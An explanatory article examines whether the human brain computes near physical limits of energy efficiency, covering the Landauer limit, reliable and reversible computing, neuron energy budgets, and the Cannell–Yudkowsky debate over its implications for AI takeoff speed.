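# Does the brain compute near the physical limits of efficiency?

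## What does it mean to say the brain is near a physical limit?

The adult human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, less than many laptop computers draw. Physics sets a minimum amount of heat that certain steps of computing must release, and the dispute over brain efficiency is about how far above that minimum the brain works. Some writers hold that nerve cells come within about a factor of ten of what is possible, so no machine could do the same work with much less energy. Others put the gap at a factor of half a million. The dispute has arisen mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, because if the brain has little room for improvement, machines that match it may have little room too. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use the word "limit" for at least four different things.

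### Neurons, spikes and pumps

A human brain packs about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, into 1.4 kilograms, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. A neuron receives input through short branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along an axon, a single longer fibre that branches at its far end. The tips of those branches form synapses, the contact points with other cells. When a signal reaches a synapse, the axon's tip releases small molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and open pores in the receiving cell.

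The signal is electrical, but ions (charged atoms) carry it instead of the electrons that carry current in a copper wire. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts below the outside, with more sodium ions outside and more potassium ions inside. If the voltage rises past a threshold, protein pores in the membrane open and sodium rushes in. This reverses the voltage for about a millisecond, until potassium flows out and restores it. This pulse is the action potential, or spike. It travels because each stretch of membrane that fires triggers the next.

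Every spike slightly reduces the differences in sodium and potassium concentration across the cell's membrane. Proteins in the membrane called ion pumps restore them. In each cycle, a pump moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel. In a neuron, one ATP provides about 20 k_BT of energy. The unit k_BT is the scale of thermal energy at temperature T, roughly the energy with which heat jostles a single molecule. At body temperature, it is about 4.3 × 10^-21 joules.

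The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the calories a person burns at rest. In the human cortex, communication uses four fifths of the energy. A resting adult gives off about 80 to 100 watts, so the brain's share is 16 to 20 watts, which fits the usual round figure. Other writers use 10 or 12 watts. The difference hardly matters here because the debate is about orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, and a factor of two is less than a third of an order of magnitude. A factor of half a million is 5.7 orders of magnitude, usually rounded to six.

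### Four claims under one slogan

The strongest claim is that the brain works near the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release. The limit is k_BT ln 2, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. It holds for any device, whatever it is made of, so if the brain came close to it, later engineers could save almost no energy by erasing bits more efficiently. At the limit, though, 20 watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Jacob Cannell, the chief defender of the brain's efficiency, uses a figure of about 10^15 synaptic operations a second. A synaptic operation is what one synapse does when one spike arrives, and it is often likened to one multiplication and one addition. At that rate, 20 watts would be enough for about seven million erasures per operation. None of the main parties thinks a synapse erases anywhere near that many bits in one operation.

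A weaker claim is that the brain is near the minimum energy for *reliable, irreversible* computing. Brains and ordinary chips are irreversible, meaning that they erase information as they compute and turn the energy of each signal into heat. They also have to get the right answer most of the time, and reasonably quickly, despite thermal noise. Cannell estimates that a highly reliable bit under these conditions requires about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), about fifty times the Landauer limit. A reversible computer could use less energy by avoiding erasure and recovering most of the signal energy. Such a machine is possible in principle but hard to build.

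When neuroscientists say the brain is near a physical limit, they usually mean the best that anything could do with ions, membranes and proteins. The pores that let ions through are so small that heat alone can flip them open or shut, so a neuron has to use many of them at once to get a dependable signal. Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that for this reason the axons of the cortex are "pretty close to the physical limit", meaning the limit for nerve fibres built from such pores. According to the same article, engineers can redesign a chip with new technology, but life has to work within a framework that evolved over 600 million years.

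How far apart these yardsticks can lie is easy to show with a made-up cell. Suppose that it has to pass on one bit, spike or no spike, and that it needs 100,000 sodium ions to do so, because a smaller current would vanish among the random flickerings of its pores. By assumption, then, no arrangement of ions and membranes could do the job with fewer. Afterwards the pumps have to push the 100,000 ions out again. At three ions per ATP that takes about 33,000 ATP, and at 20 k_BT each the bill is about 670,000 k_BT. The Landauer limit for one bit is 0.69 k_BT. So the cell does as well as any cell could, and it still spends about a million times the thermodynamic minimum. (The 100,000 is only for illustration, but it is not an absurd number. Cannell arrives at about as many charge carriers for one precise multiplication at a synapse.)

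The last claim is that the brain is near a Pareto frontier. A design lies on this frontier if no other available design beats it on one measure, such as energy, without doing worse on another, such as speed or size. For example, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its pulses by only about 40%, says Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how neurons encode information. A thin axon and a thick one can therefore both be on the frontier, since the thin one uses less energy and the thick one is faster. In a summary written for *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Cannell claims that the brain is "near the pareto frontier for practical 10W computers". Machines that use more power could still outperform it. He estimates that an artificial brain running a thousand times faster would draw about 10 kilowatts.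 His claim also depends on what counts as "practical", which is open to dispute.

### Who claims what

The dispute began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at body temperature. He attributed this to the thousands of ions that have to be pumped in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite before it can fire again. By contrast, he thinks ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to 100% efficient after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution. Brains are much younger, and general intelligence is younger still. Partly from this, he concluded that someone could in principle build a mind that needs far less computation than a human brain performs.

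Cannell, a writer on the forum LessWrong who says he has worked mostly on neuroscience, deep learning and graphics chip programming, had reached nearly the opposite view in a post, *Brain Efficiency*. The post concluded that the brain is probably within about an order of magnitude of the limits on energy efficiency for its size. He allowed that a designer who could change the size might improve efficiency by a few orders of magnitude, but only by shrinking the whole brain and so shortening its wires. In the spring of 2023 he used this conclusion to argue against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, and a number of LessWrong readers began to check his physics.

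One of them, who writes as DaemonicSigil, answered with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, much of which is about what the slogan means. DaemonicSigil argued that people who know some physics treat an appeal to thermodynamics as nearly a proof, but that Cannell's case depends on less solid judgements about which kinds of wire and circuit future engineers will find practical. Even if those judgements are right, the brain would be hard to beat because engineering limits are tight, and it would still be far from the thermodynamic limits. When another reader made the same complaint about Cannell's shorthand in the comments, Cannell replied that it was fair and that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", which is what he nearly always means.

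This qualification makes clear that he is making the claims about irreversible computing and trade-offs. He had some reason to feel misread, since *Brain Efficiency* restricts its forecast to "non-exotic, irreversible computers" near the start. But the post's summary of its energy argument refers to "fundamental thermodynamic/energy efficiency limits" without that restriction, so a reader could reasonably take him to mean the Landauer limit.

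Cannell's and Yudkowsky's numbers conflict less than they seem to once we distinguish the limits they refer to. DaemonicSigil reports Cannell's minimum for one 8-bit multiplication at a synapse as about 6,000 electronvolts, roughly 320,000 times the Landauer limit. A brain exactly at Cannell's limit would therefore exceed Landauer's by a factor not far from Yudkowsky's half a million, and both men could be right about their own ratio. Cannell rejects this reconciliation because he thinks Yudkowsky was also talking about conventional computing. His reason is that the energy used to pump ions along an axon would be irrelevant in a comparison with an exotic machine that uses hardly any energy on its wires.

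Yudkowsky and Cannell plainly disagree about whether the job needs so many particles. In the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* thread, Yudkowsky said he could not see how a process that irreversibly moves some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions per spike could come within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse uses them to store a connection strength, multiply the incoming signal by it and adjust it afterwards, and that a multiplication done with noisy carriers needs many of them to be precise. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained why the redundancy was *necessary*.

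The other readers who checked the argument, including Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr, spent much of their time on wires, which Cannell thinks account for a large part of the brain's unavoidable energy use. They did not persuade Cannell, but they did influence the organiser of a small prize contest for such checks. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, reported in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had become much more sceptical.

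Laughlin, Balasubramanian and their colleagues study how nerve cells trade energy against noise and speed, and are not part of this dispute. They discussed with Scientific American whether physics prevents evolution from producing a more intelligent animal. Their work is the best evidence about real neurons, but it bears directly only on the claim about ions and membranes. All of these questions are easily confused with another, which is how brains compare with today's machines. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems. That may well be true even if both are far from any physical limit.

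### From neurons to takeoff

Cannell's reason for caring about all this is an argument about the future of AI. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Physics fixes a minimum energy for each reliable step of conventional computing.
2. Axons and synapses already work within about an order of magnitude of that minimum.
3. Engineered hardware faces the same minimum, so it cannot do much better per operation. Tiny machines built by nanotechnology cannot do much better than living cells either, because cells already copy DNA and rearrange matter for close to the least possible energy.
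4. The evolutionary process that tuned the brain's hardware also tuned its way of learning, over the same stretch of time, so the brain's "software" is probably good as well.
5. An AI that has drawn level with the brain will therefore find little slack to exploit by redesigning itself. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, will be gradual and will not be over in days.

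If step 2 is false and there are six orders of magnitude of room for improvement, Cannell reckons that computer hardware could keep improving at current rates for perhaps two decades after it had matched the brain. An AI that improved its own hardware might make the same progress in much less time. He concedes that the part about software is "softer and less quantitative" than the rest.

Much also depends on which limit step 2 refers to. If neuroscientists showed that no axon made of membrane and protein could be thinner or use less energy, that would be an important finding about animals, but step 3 would not follow, because computers don't have to be made of membrane and protein. A limit on irreversible computing also applies to machines that compute irreversibly. But it restricts only the amount of computing per joule, and a data centre can increase its energy supply in a way that a brain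 cannot.

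## What do the laws of thermodynamics require of a computation?

### Counting states

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the Landauer limit in 1961 by applying the second law of thermodynamics to computer memory. Under this law, the total entropy of a closed system never falls. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. If the states are equally likely, it equals Boltzmann's constant k_B times the natural logarithm of their number.

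A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k_B ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to k_B ln 1, which is zero. The surroundings must gain at least the k_B ln 2 that the cell lost, which means that the number of states open to them must at least double. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Adding k_B ln 2 of entropy to surroundings at temperature T therefore takes k_B T ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules, or about 0.0185 electronvolts.

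Copying one bit over another has the same minimum. Steven Byrnes points out in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that two bits can be in four configurations (00, 01, 10, 11) before the copy but only two (00 and 11) after it, so copying also halves the number of states.

Landauer's formula covers a special case, with two equally likely states and surroundings at one temperature. Physicists have since extended it with stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of small systems that fluctuate and are far from equilibrium. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute gives the general rule that any computation must release heat of at least k_BT multiplied by the drop in entropy. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Two random input bits carry two bits of entropy,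 while the output, which is 0 three times in four, carries 0.81. If the gate discards its inputs, entropy drops by 1.19 bits, or 0.82 nats, so the gate must release at least 0.82 k_BT of heat.

### Erasing a bit in the laboratory

Nobody tested the limit for fifty years, partly because 3 × 10^-21 joules is so little heat. According to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), tests became possible after physicists learned to calculate from a small particle's path alone how much heat it gives off, and to shape laser traps into memory cells.

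*Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020) describes the first test of the Landauer limit, carried out in 2012 with a silica bead two micrometres across. A laser beam switches between two nearby points so fast that it acts on the bead like two steady wells with a barrier between them. The bead represents 0 when it is in the left well and 1 when it is in the right. To erase the bit, the experimenters lower the barrier, drive the bead into the right well wherever it started, and raise the barrier again. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports that the average heat released approaches the Landauer limit as the erasure cycles get longer.

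The limit applies to the average heat released. Dillenschneider and Lutz (2008), in *Memory erasure in small systems*, calculated that a single erasure can release less, because at this scale the heat fluctuates from one run to the next.

The cycles had to be long largely because of friction. Suppose that the wells are a micrometre apart and the bead crosses in one second. By the standard formula for drag on a sphere in water, the crossing produces about 2 × 10^-20 joules of heat. That is nearly five k_BT, far more than the 0.69 k_BT that the experiment was meant to detect. The drag heat is inversely proportional to the crossing time, so over a hundred seconds it shrinks to a twentieth of k_BT. But the bead is enormous by molecular standards. If the same formula holds for a particle a thousand times smaller that moves a thousandth of the distance, that particle could produce equally little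 drag heat in a billionth of the time. The slowness of the experiment therefore doesn't show that low-heat erasure must take seconds.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) notes that the experimenters in the 2012 test lacked full control over the shape of the wells and could not erase the bit completely. A later experiment replaced the laser wells with a feedback trap, which tracks the particle and pushes it as though real wells were there, and the average heat again came down to the limit. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014), Hong and colleagues tested something closer to a hard disk. They slowly erased tiny magnetic islands by applying magnetic fields along two axes, and the energy lost agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

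These single-purpose devices aren't used for computing, but they make it hard to argue that some further law keeps the energy needed to erase a bit far above k_BT ln 2.

### What 20 watts can buy

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) uses four methods. One of them, which he calls the limit method, starts from the Landauer limit. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this limit gives a ceiling of roughly 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. The calculation should use the temperature of the blood and skull, because the brain has to get rid of its entropy through them.

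An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it discards at least eight bits unless the machine keeps the inputs. At eight bits per operation, an ideal 20-watt computer could do about 9 × 10^20 operations a second. Today's digital multipliers also discard bits at intermediate steps, about 512 for an 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the rate to about 10^19 a second.

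These are upper limits on erasures, and a 20-watt light bulb at the brain's temperature would have the same limit even though it computes nothing. The brain also releases heat for many reasons. Loose estimates that Carlsmith quotes suggest that 40% of its energy goes on tasks other than signalling. The calculation rules out the brain erasing 10^23 bits a second, but it is equally compatible with 10^21 and 10^12.

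A limit on erasures also doesn't automatically limit useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of finding the two primes whose product is a given number. The number determines the primes and the primes determine the number, so in principle nothing need be erased, although the search may take an immense number of steps. To get from erasures to computing power, he must also assume that one ordinary arithmetic operation can stand in for whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit. Riedel and Jared Kaplan, a physicist then at Johns Hopkins University, both find this very likely. Riedel argues that programmers erase bits all the time, and that a brain has to discard most of what reaches the eye to decide which way to dodge a rock.

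Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than about 7 × 10^21 operations a second, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software. He says the arguments he finds most persuasive hardly use Landauer's principle. They are based on the heat that spikes and synapses give off, which is many times k_BT.

None of the three physicists thinks that the brain is close to the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, Kaplan says that the brain's actual computation is almost certainly many orders of magnitude below the ceiling. He compares this way of bounding it to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election at the population of the world. Riedel gives the example of the signal to kick a leg. The signal only has to specify how hard the muscle should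 pull, which takes few bits, but the nerves use vastly more energy than the minimum for that many bits. He suspects that such a large and complicated structure needs the redundancy.

Wolpert is more cautious and accepts the calculation only as a first pass. A rigorous version would be a large research project, because the brain continually takes in new inputs and runs many computations at once while its total entropy barely changes. He also points out that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, come within about a factor of a hundred of Landauer's bound. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, though he says he doesn't know.

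Three interviews are thin evidence, and Carlsmith warns that he did not try to choose a representative sample of experts. But the experts' reasons don't depend on their authority. For the brain to be near the limit, each synaptic operation would have to involve those seven million erasures, and nobody has proposed where they would occur.

### How much energy does a reliable bit need?

Cannell has no quarrel with most of this. His yardstick is the reliable bit, which he claims needs 0.1 to 1 electronvolt.

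The physics behind the claim is sound. A bit persists because an energy barrier separates its two states. Molecules constantly knock against the bit, and each knock has a chance of roughly exp(−E/k_BT) of carrying it over a barrier of height E. At room temperature k_BT is 0.0259 electronvolts, so we can check the error rates in Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*.

| Bit energy | exp(−E/k_BT) at 300 kelvin | Error rate given by Cannell |
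|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 eV | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 eV | 1.6 × 10^-17 | 10^-25 |

The first two rows agree well enough, but the last is off by eight orders of magnitude. An error rate of 10^-25 would take about 1.5 electronvolts. The mistake matters less than one might expect, because once the barrier is high, making a switch ten times more reliable takes only another 2.3 k_BT, or 0.06 electronvolts. Even at the corrected rate, a chip with a billion switches, each working a billion times a second, would make only about 16 thermal errors a second. At 0.1 electronvolts, one operation in fifty would fail.

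In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high barrier but disputes that the barrier's height determines how much heat the machine must produce. The energy has to be present while the bit is in use, but in principle the machine can recover most of it afterwards, leaving only k_BT ln 2 to become heat. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, the best-known researcher on reversible computing. DaemonicSigil replied that the relevant section merely assumes all the bit energy is lost, and that Frank goes on to explain how to recover part of it.

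Cannell answered that every conventional machine does lose all the energy it uses to represent a bit, and that Landauer, Frank and the engineers Zhirnov and Cavin all understand this. A chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and loses the energy when it later drains the charge. Cannell had strong support from Frank, who wrote that any reliable, irreversible device must dissipate about one electronvolt per operation, whatever it is made of.

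Frank later commented on DaemonicSigil's follow-up post about the *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). He wrote that he had been talking about conventional designs, which erase bits "by simply discarding the signal energy". More elaborate methods can in theory get closer to k_BT ln 2, though they generally take longer. Cannell is therefore right about the chips people build, though DaemonicSigil is right about what thermodynamics requires.

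The factor of fifty matters less than the intensity of the argument suggests. Even if a reliable bit operation takes the full electronvolt Cannell claims, twenty watts would be enough for 1.2 × 10^20 of them a second, or about 120,000 for each of his 10^15 synaptic operations per second. Whether the brain is near a limit for reliable, irreversible computing therefore depends almost entirely on how many bit operations, or how many ions, one synaptic operation needs.

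### The price of haste

Cannell also made the stronger claim that k_BT ln 2 is enough only if the erasure takes nearly infinite time or fails half the time. This looks wrong. The half might come from putting E = k_BT ln 2 into the error formula, which gives exactly one half. But E in that formula is the height of a barrier, while the Landauer limit is an amount of heat. An erasure can use a high barrier and still release little heat.

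DaemonicSigil's follow-up post shows how. A particle hops at random between two states of equal energy, and an operator slowly raises the energy of one of them. The operator does work only when the particle is in the rising state. If the energy rises slowly enough, the probability of that is 1/(1 + exp(E/k_BT)), where E is the energy difference between the states, so it shrinks as E grows. The total work from E = 0 to a very high E is k_BT ln 2. By then the particle is almost certainly in the low state, so the erasure is reliable even though it takes little work. Raising the energy faster gives the particle less time to hop out of the rising state, so it is there more often and the operator has to do more work.

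He then simulated several procedures with an error rate of 10^-15, measuring time in units of τ, roughly the time the particle takes to hop between neighbouring states. Two states with no barrier between them needed 0.79 k_BT and 139τ. The procedure in Landauer's own paper, which keeps a high barrier in place and lifts the particle over it, needed about 20 k_BT. His reliable, low-energy procedure used four states in a row. The outer two held the bit, and the inner two started at high energy, so they acted as the barrier. He first lowered the inner states and raised the outer ones, which moved the particle gently inwards and returned most of the energy. With the barrier gone, he performed an ordinary slow erasure between the inner two. The whole sequence took 1,200τ and used 0.81 k_BT, only 17% above the Landauer limit.

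Wolpert splits the energy used by any computation into the Landauer minimum and whatever the physical process wastes by being thermodynamically irreversible. The waste is about 0.12 k_BT in the four-state procedure and more than 19 k_BT in the double well. Both erase one bit, so the difference comes from how each device runs.

Cannell objected that 0.81 k_BT is an average over many trials and is a poor guide to erasing one particular bit at one particular moment. But in the simulation only the energy varies from trial to trial, and the erasure itself fails once in 10^15 attempts. His better objection was that the controls that raise and lower the energy levels are made of particles in wells of their own, and moving them reliably should take an electronvolt each. DaemonicSigil replied that the levels move the same way in every cycle, whatever the bit was, so the controls carry no information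 that needs erasing. He suggested a wheel with electric charges fixed to its rim, which shifts the levels just by turning past them.

DaemonicSigil has the stronger argument in principle, since Landauer's own derivation also relies on someone lifting a well. In practice, the controls could easily use more energy than the erasure. Frank made this point about most published schemes and added that only a detailed analysis of a concrete mechanism would settle it. The delay may be less of a problem, because a machine that erases slowly can run a hundred erasers in parallel. After trying a few cases, DaemonicSigil suspects, but did not prove, that the time grows only with the logarithm of the reliability, so each tenfold increase in reliability adds about the same delay.

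### Computing without erasing

Erasing a bit releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, whatever the method. Once a machine reaches that limit, it can reduce its heat further only by erasing fewer bits. Charles Bennett began studying algorithms that do this in 1973, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*. Each step of these algorithms is logically reversible, meaning that its input can be worked out from its output. Multiplication normally isn't reversible, because 12 could have come from 3 × 4 or 2 × 6, but it becomes reversible if the machine also keeps one of the factors (provided that factor isn't zero).

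A computer that saves its intermediate results instead of erasing them fills up its memory. Bennett's solution is to compute forwards, copy out the answer, and then run the program backwards. This turns each intermediate result back into what it came from, so the memory ends up blank without any erasure. According to Riedel, the method slows large computations by a factor of two or three at worst.

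Some experimental evidence supports the physics. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews a test in which experimenters moved electric charge through a resistor slowly, without erasing any known information, and the energy lost was much less than k_BT ln 2.

Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves energy in a machine that is used more than once. He told Open Philanthropy that the old input and everything stored during the computation must be cleared before the next job, which cancels the energy savings. He added that contemporary statistical physicists mostly regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

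Running the program backwards seems to answer the first half of Wolpert's objection, since it clears the intermediate results without erasing them. The input and the answer remain, but Riedel replies that for most interesting computations they are tiny compared with the intermediate results. Suppose a program takes in 100 bits, gives out 100, and discards ten bits at each of a million steps. An ordinary run erases ten million bits, while a reversible run leaves at most 200 to erase, 50,000 times fewer. The reduction would be much smaller for a program that reads a lot of data and does little with it. Wolpert's objection therefore limits the gain for some tasks but does not seem to eliminate it in general.

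The hardware is a more serious obstacle. A reversible program saves nothing if the device running it wastes thousands of k_BT at each step. Riedel thinks switching to reversible computing isn't worthwhile until that waste comes down. According to Open Philanthropy's 2020 report, Frank regards the trade-off between wasted energy and speed as the biggest current challenge.

Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's experts, allowed that brains might have come to rely on reversible computing if evolution had found a usable mechanism early on. Kaplan thinks this is very unlikely. Neurons are large and warm, and they make their signals big to stand out above the noise, which already rules out thermodynamic reversibility. They also depend on diffusion, as when neurotransmitters spread across a synapse, and diffusion always increases entropy. On this view, the energy of every signal ends up as heat,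 and the brain's efficiency depends on how large its signals have to be.

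## How much energy does the brain spend on a signal?

Measuring ATP directly in a living human brain is highly invasive, so neuroscientists mostly estimate how much energy a signal uses. They count the ions that cross the membrane and calculate how much energy the pumps need to move them back. These estimates have changed considerably since 2001, largely because a figure taken from squid turned out to be wrong for mammals.

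### From ions to ATP

Most later energy budgets start from Attwell and Laughlin's budget for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). Grey matter is the tissue that holds the cell bodies, dendrites and most of the synapses. For a spike, they first calculate how many sodium ions must enter the neuron. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor, so the least charge that must enter is its capacitance multiplied by the change in voltage. Dividing this by the charge on one ion gives the minimum number of ions, which is about 290 million for a typical rat neuron.

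Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four to get 1.15 billion ions. They did so because in the squid's giant axon, potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, so extra sodium must enter to compensate. Pumping out three sodium ions takes one ATP, so one spike uses 384 million ATP. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes this figure from the paper. At the assumed rate of four spikes a second, the neuron uses about 1.5 billion ATP a second on spikes.

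The other uses of energy can be estimated in the same way. At a synapse, the neurotransmitter glutamate lets more sodium into the receiving cell. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that pumping it out uses 1.1 billion ATP a second, according to *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation*. Sodium also leaks into a neuron at rest, and pumping that out uses another 340 million. In the total energy budget, spikes used 47% of the signalling energy, the receiving side of synapses 34%, and resting potentials 13%.

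Counting ions leaves out the energy spent on housekeeping, the work of keeping a cell alive and in repair. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one such process at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured the change in oxygen use. Rebuilding the two kinds of protein filament that give cells their shape used 25% and 22% of the oxygen, making fats used another 18%, and making proteins used little. These brains were still growing, so the shares may differ in adults.

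### Why the budgets changed

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the rodent figures to the human cortex, where neurons have longer fibres and make more synapses. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, including its effects at about 17,500 synapses. The currents it sets off in the receiving cells account for slightly more than half of this total, and carrying the spike along the axon accounts for a third.

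Lennie then calculated how often neurons can fire on the cortex's energy supply. Measurements of glucose use imply that the human cortex makes 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. About half of that drives the ion pumps, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 a minute for spikes after the pumps have maintained the resting potentials. That is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds. If a neuron sends a strong signal by firing 50 times a second, only about one in 312 can do so at any moment.

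In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) replaced the squid's factor of four with 1.24, which other researchers had measured in the main neurons of the mammalian cortex. This cut the estimated energy of a spike by 69%, to the 119 million ATP molecules given in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. The estimate of total signalling energy fell by about a third, and synapses became the largest item in the energy budget.

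*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* suggests that the early budgets also gave synapses too little energy because they assumed too low a chance that a spike makes a synapse release its neurotransmitter. This explanation is less well documented than the squid error. Lennie had assumed that release succeeds half the time, while Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* gives a success rate of only 20%. If 20% is typical, the explanation looks doubtful for Lennie's budget at least. The paper also cites a further revision, by Harris and colleagues, in which synapses again use the most energy.

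*The metabolic costs of cognition*, a review by Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), gives more recent shares. The table below shows all four budgets as percentages of total energy use, including housekeeping. To make them comparable, we reduced Attwell and Laughlin's shares by a quarter, the fraction they allow for housekeeping, and divided Lennie's 13% for spiking between spikes and synapses using his breakdown of the energy used by a single spike.

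| Budget | Spikes | Synapses | Resting potentials | Housekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin, rodent | 35 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Lennie, human | 5 | 8 | 38 | 49 |
| Howarth and colleagues, rodent | 16 | 44 | 15 | 25 |
| Jamadar and colleagues, grey matter | 9 | 61 | 20 | 11 |

Lennie's row differs so much mainly because he estimates that neurons rarely fire. His figures for energy per spike include the squid factor, but replacing it with 1.24 would raise the firing rate that the energy supply can sustain only to about 0.23 spikes a second, compared with the four that Howarth and colleagues assume. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between species, since Lennie reports that human cortex uses a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex, even though each spike uses more than three times as much energy in humans.

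The total is much more certain than the individual shares. Howarth and colleagues' budget comes to 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute if housekeeping uses a quarter of the energy, and 40.7 if it uses half. Measured use in rat cortex is 33 to 50, so the method estimates the total to within a factor of two. The shares also vary between parts of the brain. In white matter, which contains the brain's long-distance connections, Jamadar and colleagues attribute 58% of the energy to resting potentials and only 1% to action potentials.

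### Computation and communication

None of these budgets separates the energy a neuron uses to compute from the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere. Levy and Calvert (2020) tried to separate the two in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*. In their scheme, a neuron computes by gathering inputs from its synapses until it has enough to fire. Sending the spike down the axon and releasing neurotransmitter at the far end count as communication.

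Their revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, published in a journal in 2021, estimated that the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP on computation and 3.5 watts on long-distance communication, 35 times as much. (The usual figure of 20 watts for the brain refers to glucose, and cells lose much of its energy when they turn it into ATP.) They also calculated that a neuron would compute the most bits per joule if it needed about 2,000 successful synaptic inputs before it fired, not far from the 2,500 they derived from data.

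Levy and Calvert estimate that the brain's computation, despite its low power use, takes 10^8 times as much energy as the Landauer limit. A rough check using their numbers gives a similar result. If 19 billion neurons share 0.1 watts, each gets about 5 × 10^-12 watts. The first version of the paper put a neuron's short-term information rate at a little over seven bits a second. At that rate, each bit takes about 7.5 × 10^-13 joules, or 250 million times the Landauer limit.

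Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts for computation is harder to reconcile with the other budgets. Howarth and colleagues estimate that half of all signalling energy is used on the receiving side of synapses, where Levy and Calvert's computation seems to take place. Different labels don't obviously explain why one budget gives half of the energy and the other a thirty-sixth. Levy and Calvert's audit is better evidence for the huge gap per bit than for the exact split, because the gap would still be huge if the estimate were off by a factor of ten.

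The gap can disappear if computation is defined more narrowly. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication inside the cell, which leaves one part in 50,000 for computation. They predicted that one aspect of this computation would run near the physical limit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) goes further and counts a single proton's movement in the voltage sensor of an ion channel as one logical operation, and the ion currents that follow only as amplification. It estimates that the cortex performs 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second, which would take only 3.6 watts at the Landauer limit.

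Counting every channel opening as a separate operation seems to overstate how much the brain computes. The many channels that open during a spike are mostly responding to the same event, and the next neuron receives one spike however many channels took part. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports a similar result from a mathematical model, which puts neural computation and communication together at 1.26 times the Landauer limit. If that figure applied to the brain's full 20 watts, each synaptic operation would again require millions of erasures. If it applies to less, the calculation leaves out most of the brain's energy use.

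### Thinking harder costs little more

A person's brain uses only slightly more energy when working hard at a problem than when daydreaming. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed brain-scanning studies that track glucose use and blood flow, and concluded that the brain uses about 5% more energy during goal-directed tasks than at rest, or one extra watt for a 20-watt brain. *The restless brain* points out that Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues observed more than fifty years ago that tasks barely change the brain's energy consumption.

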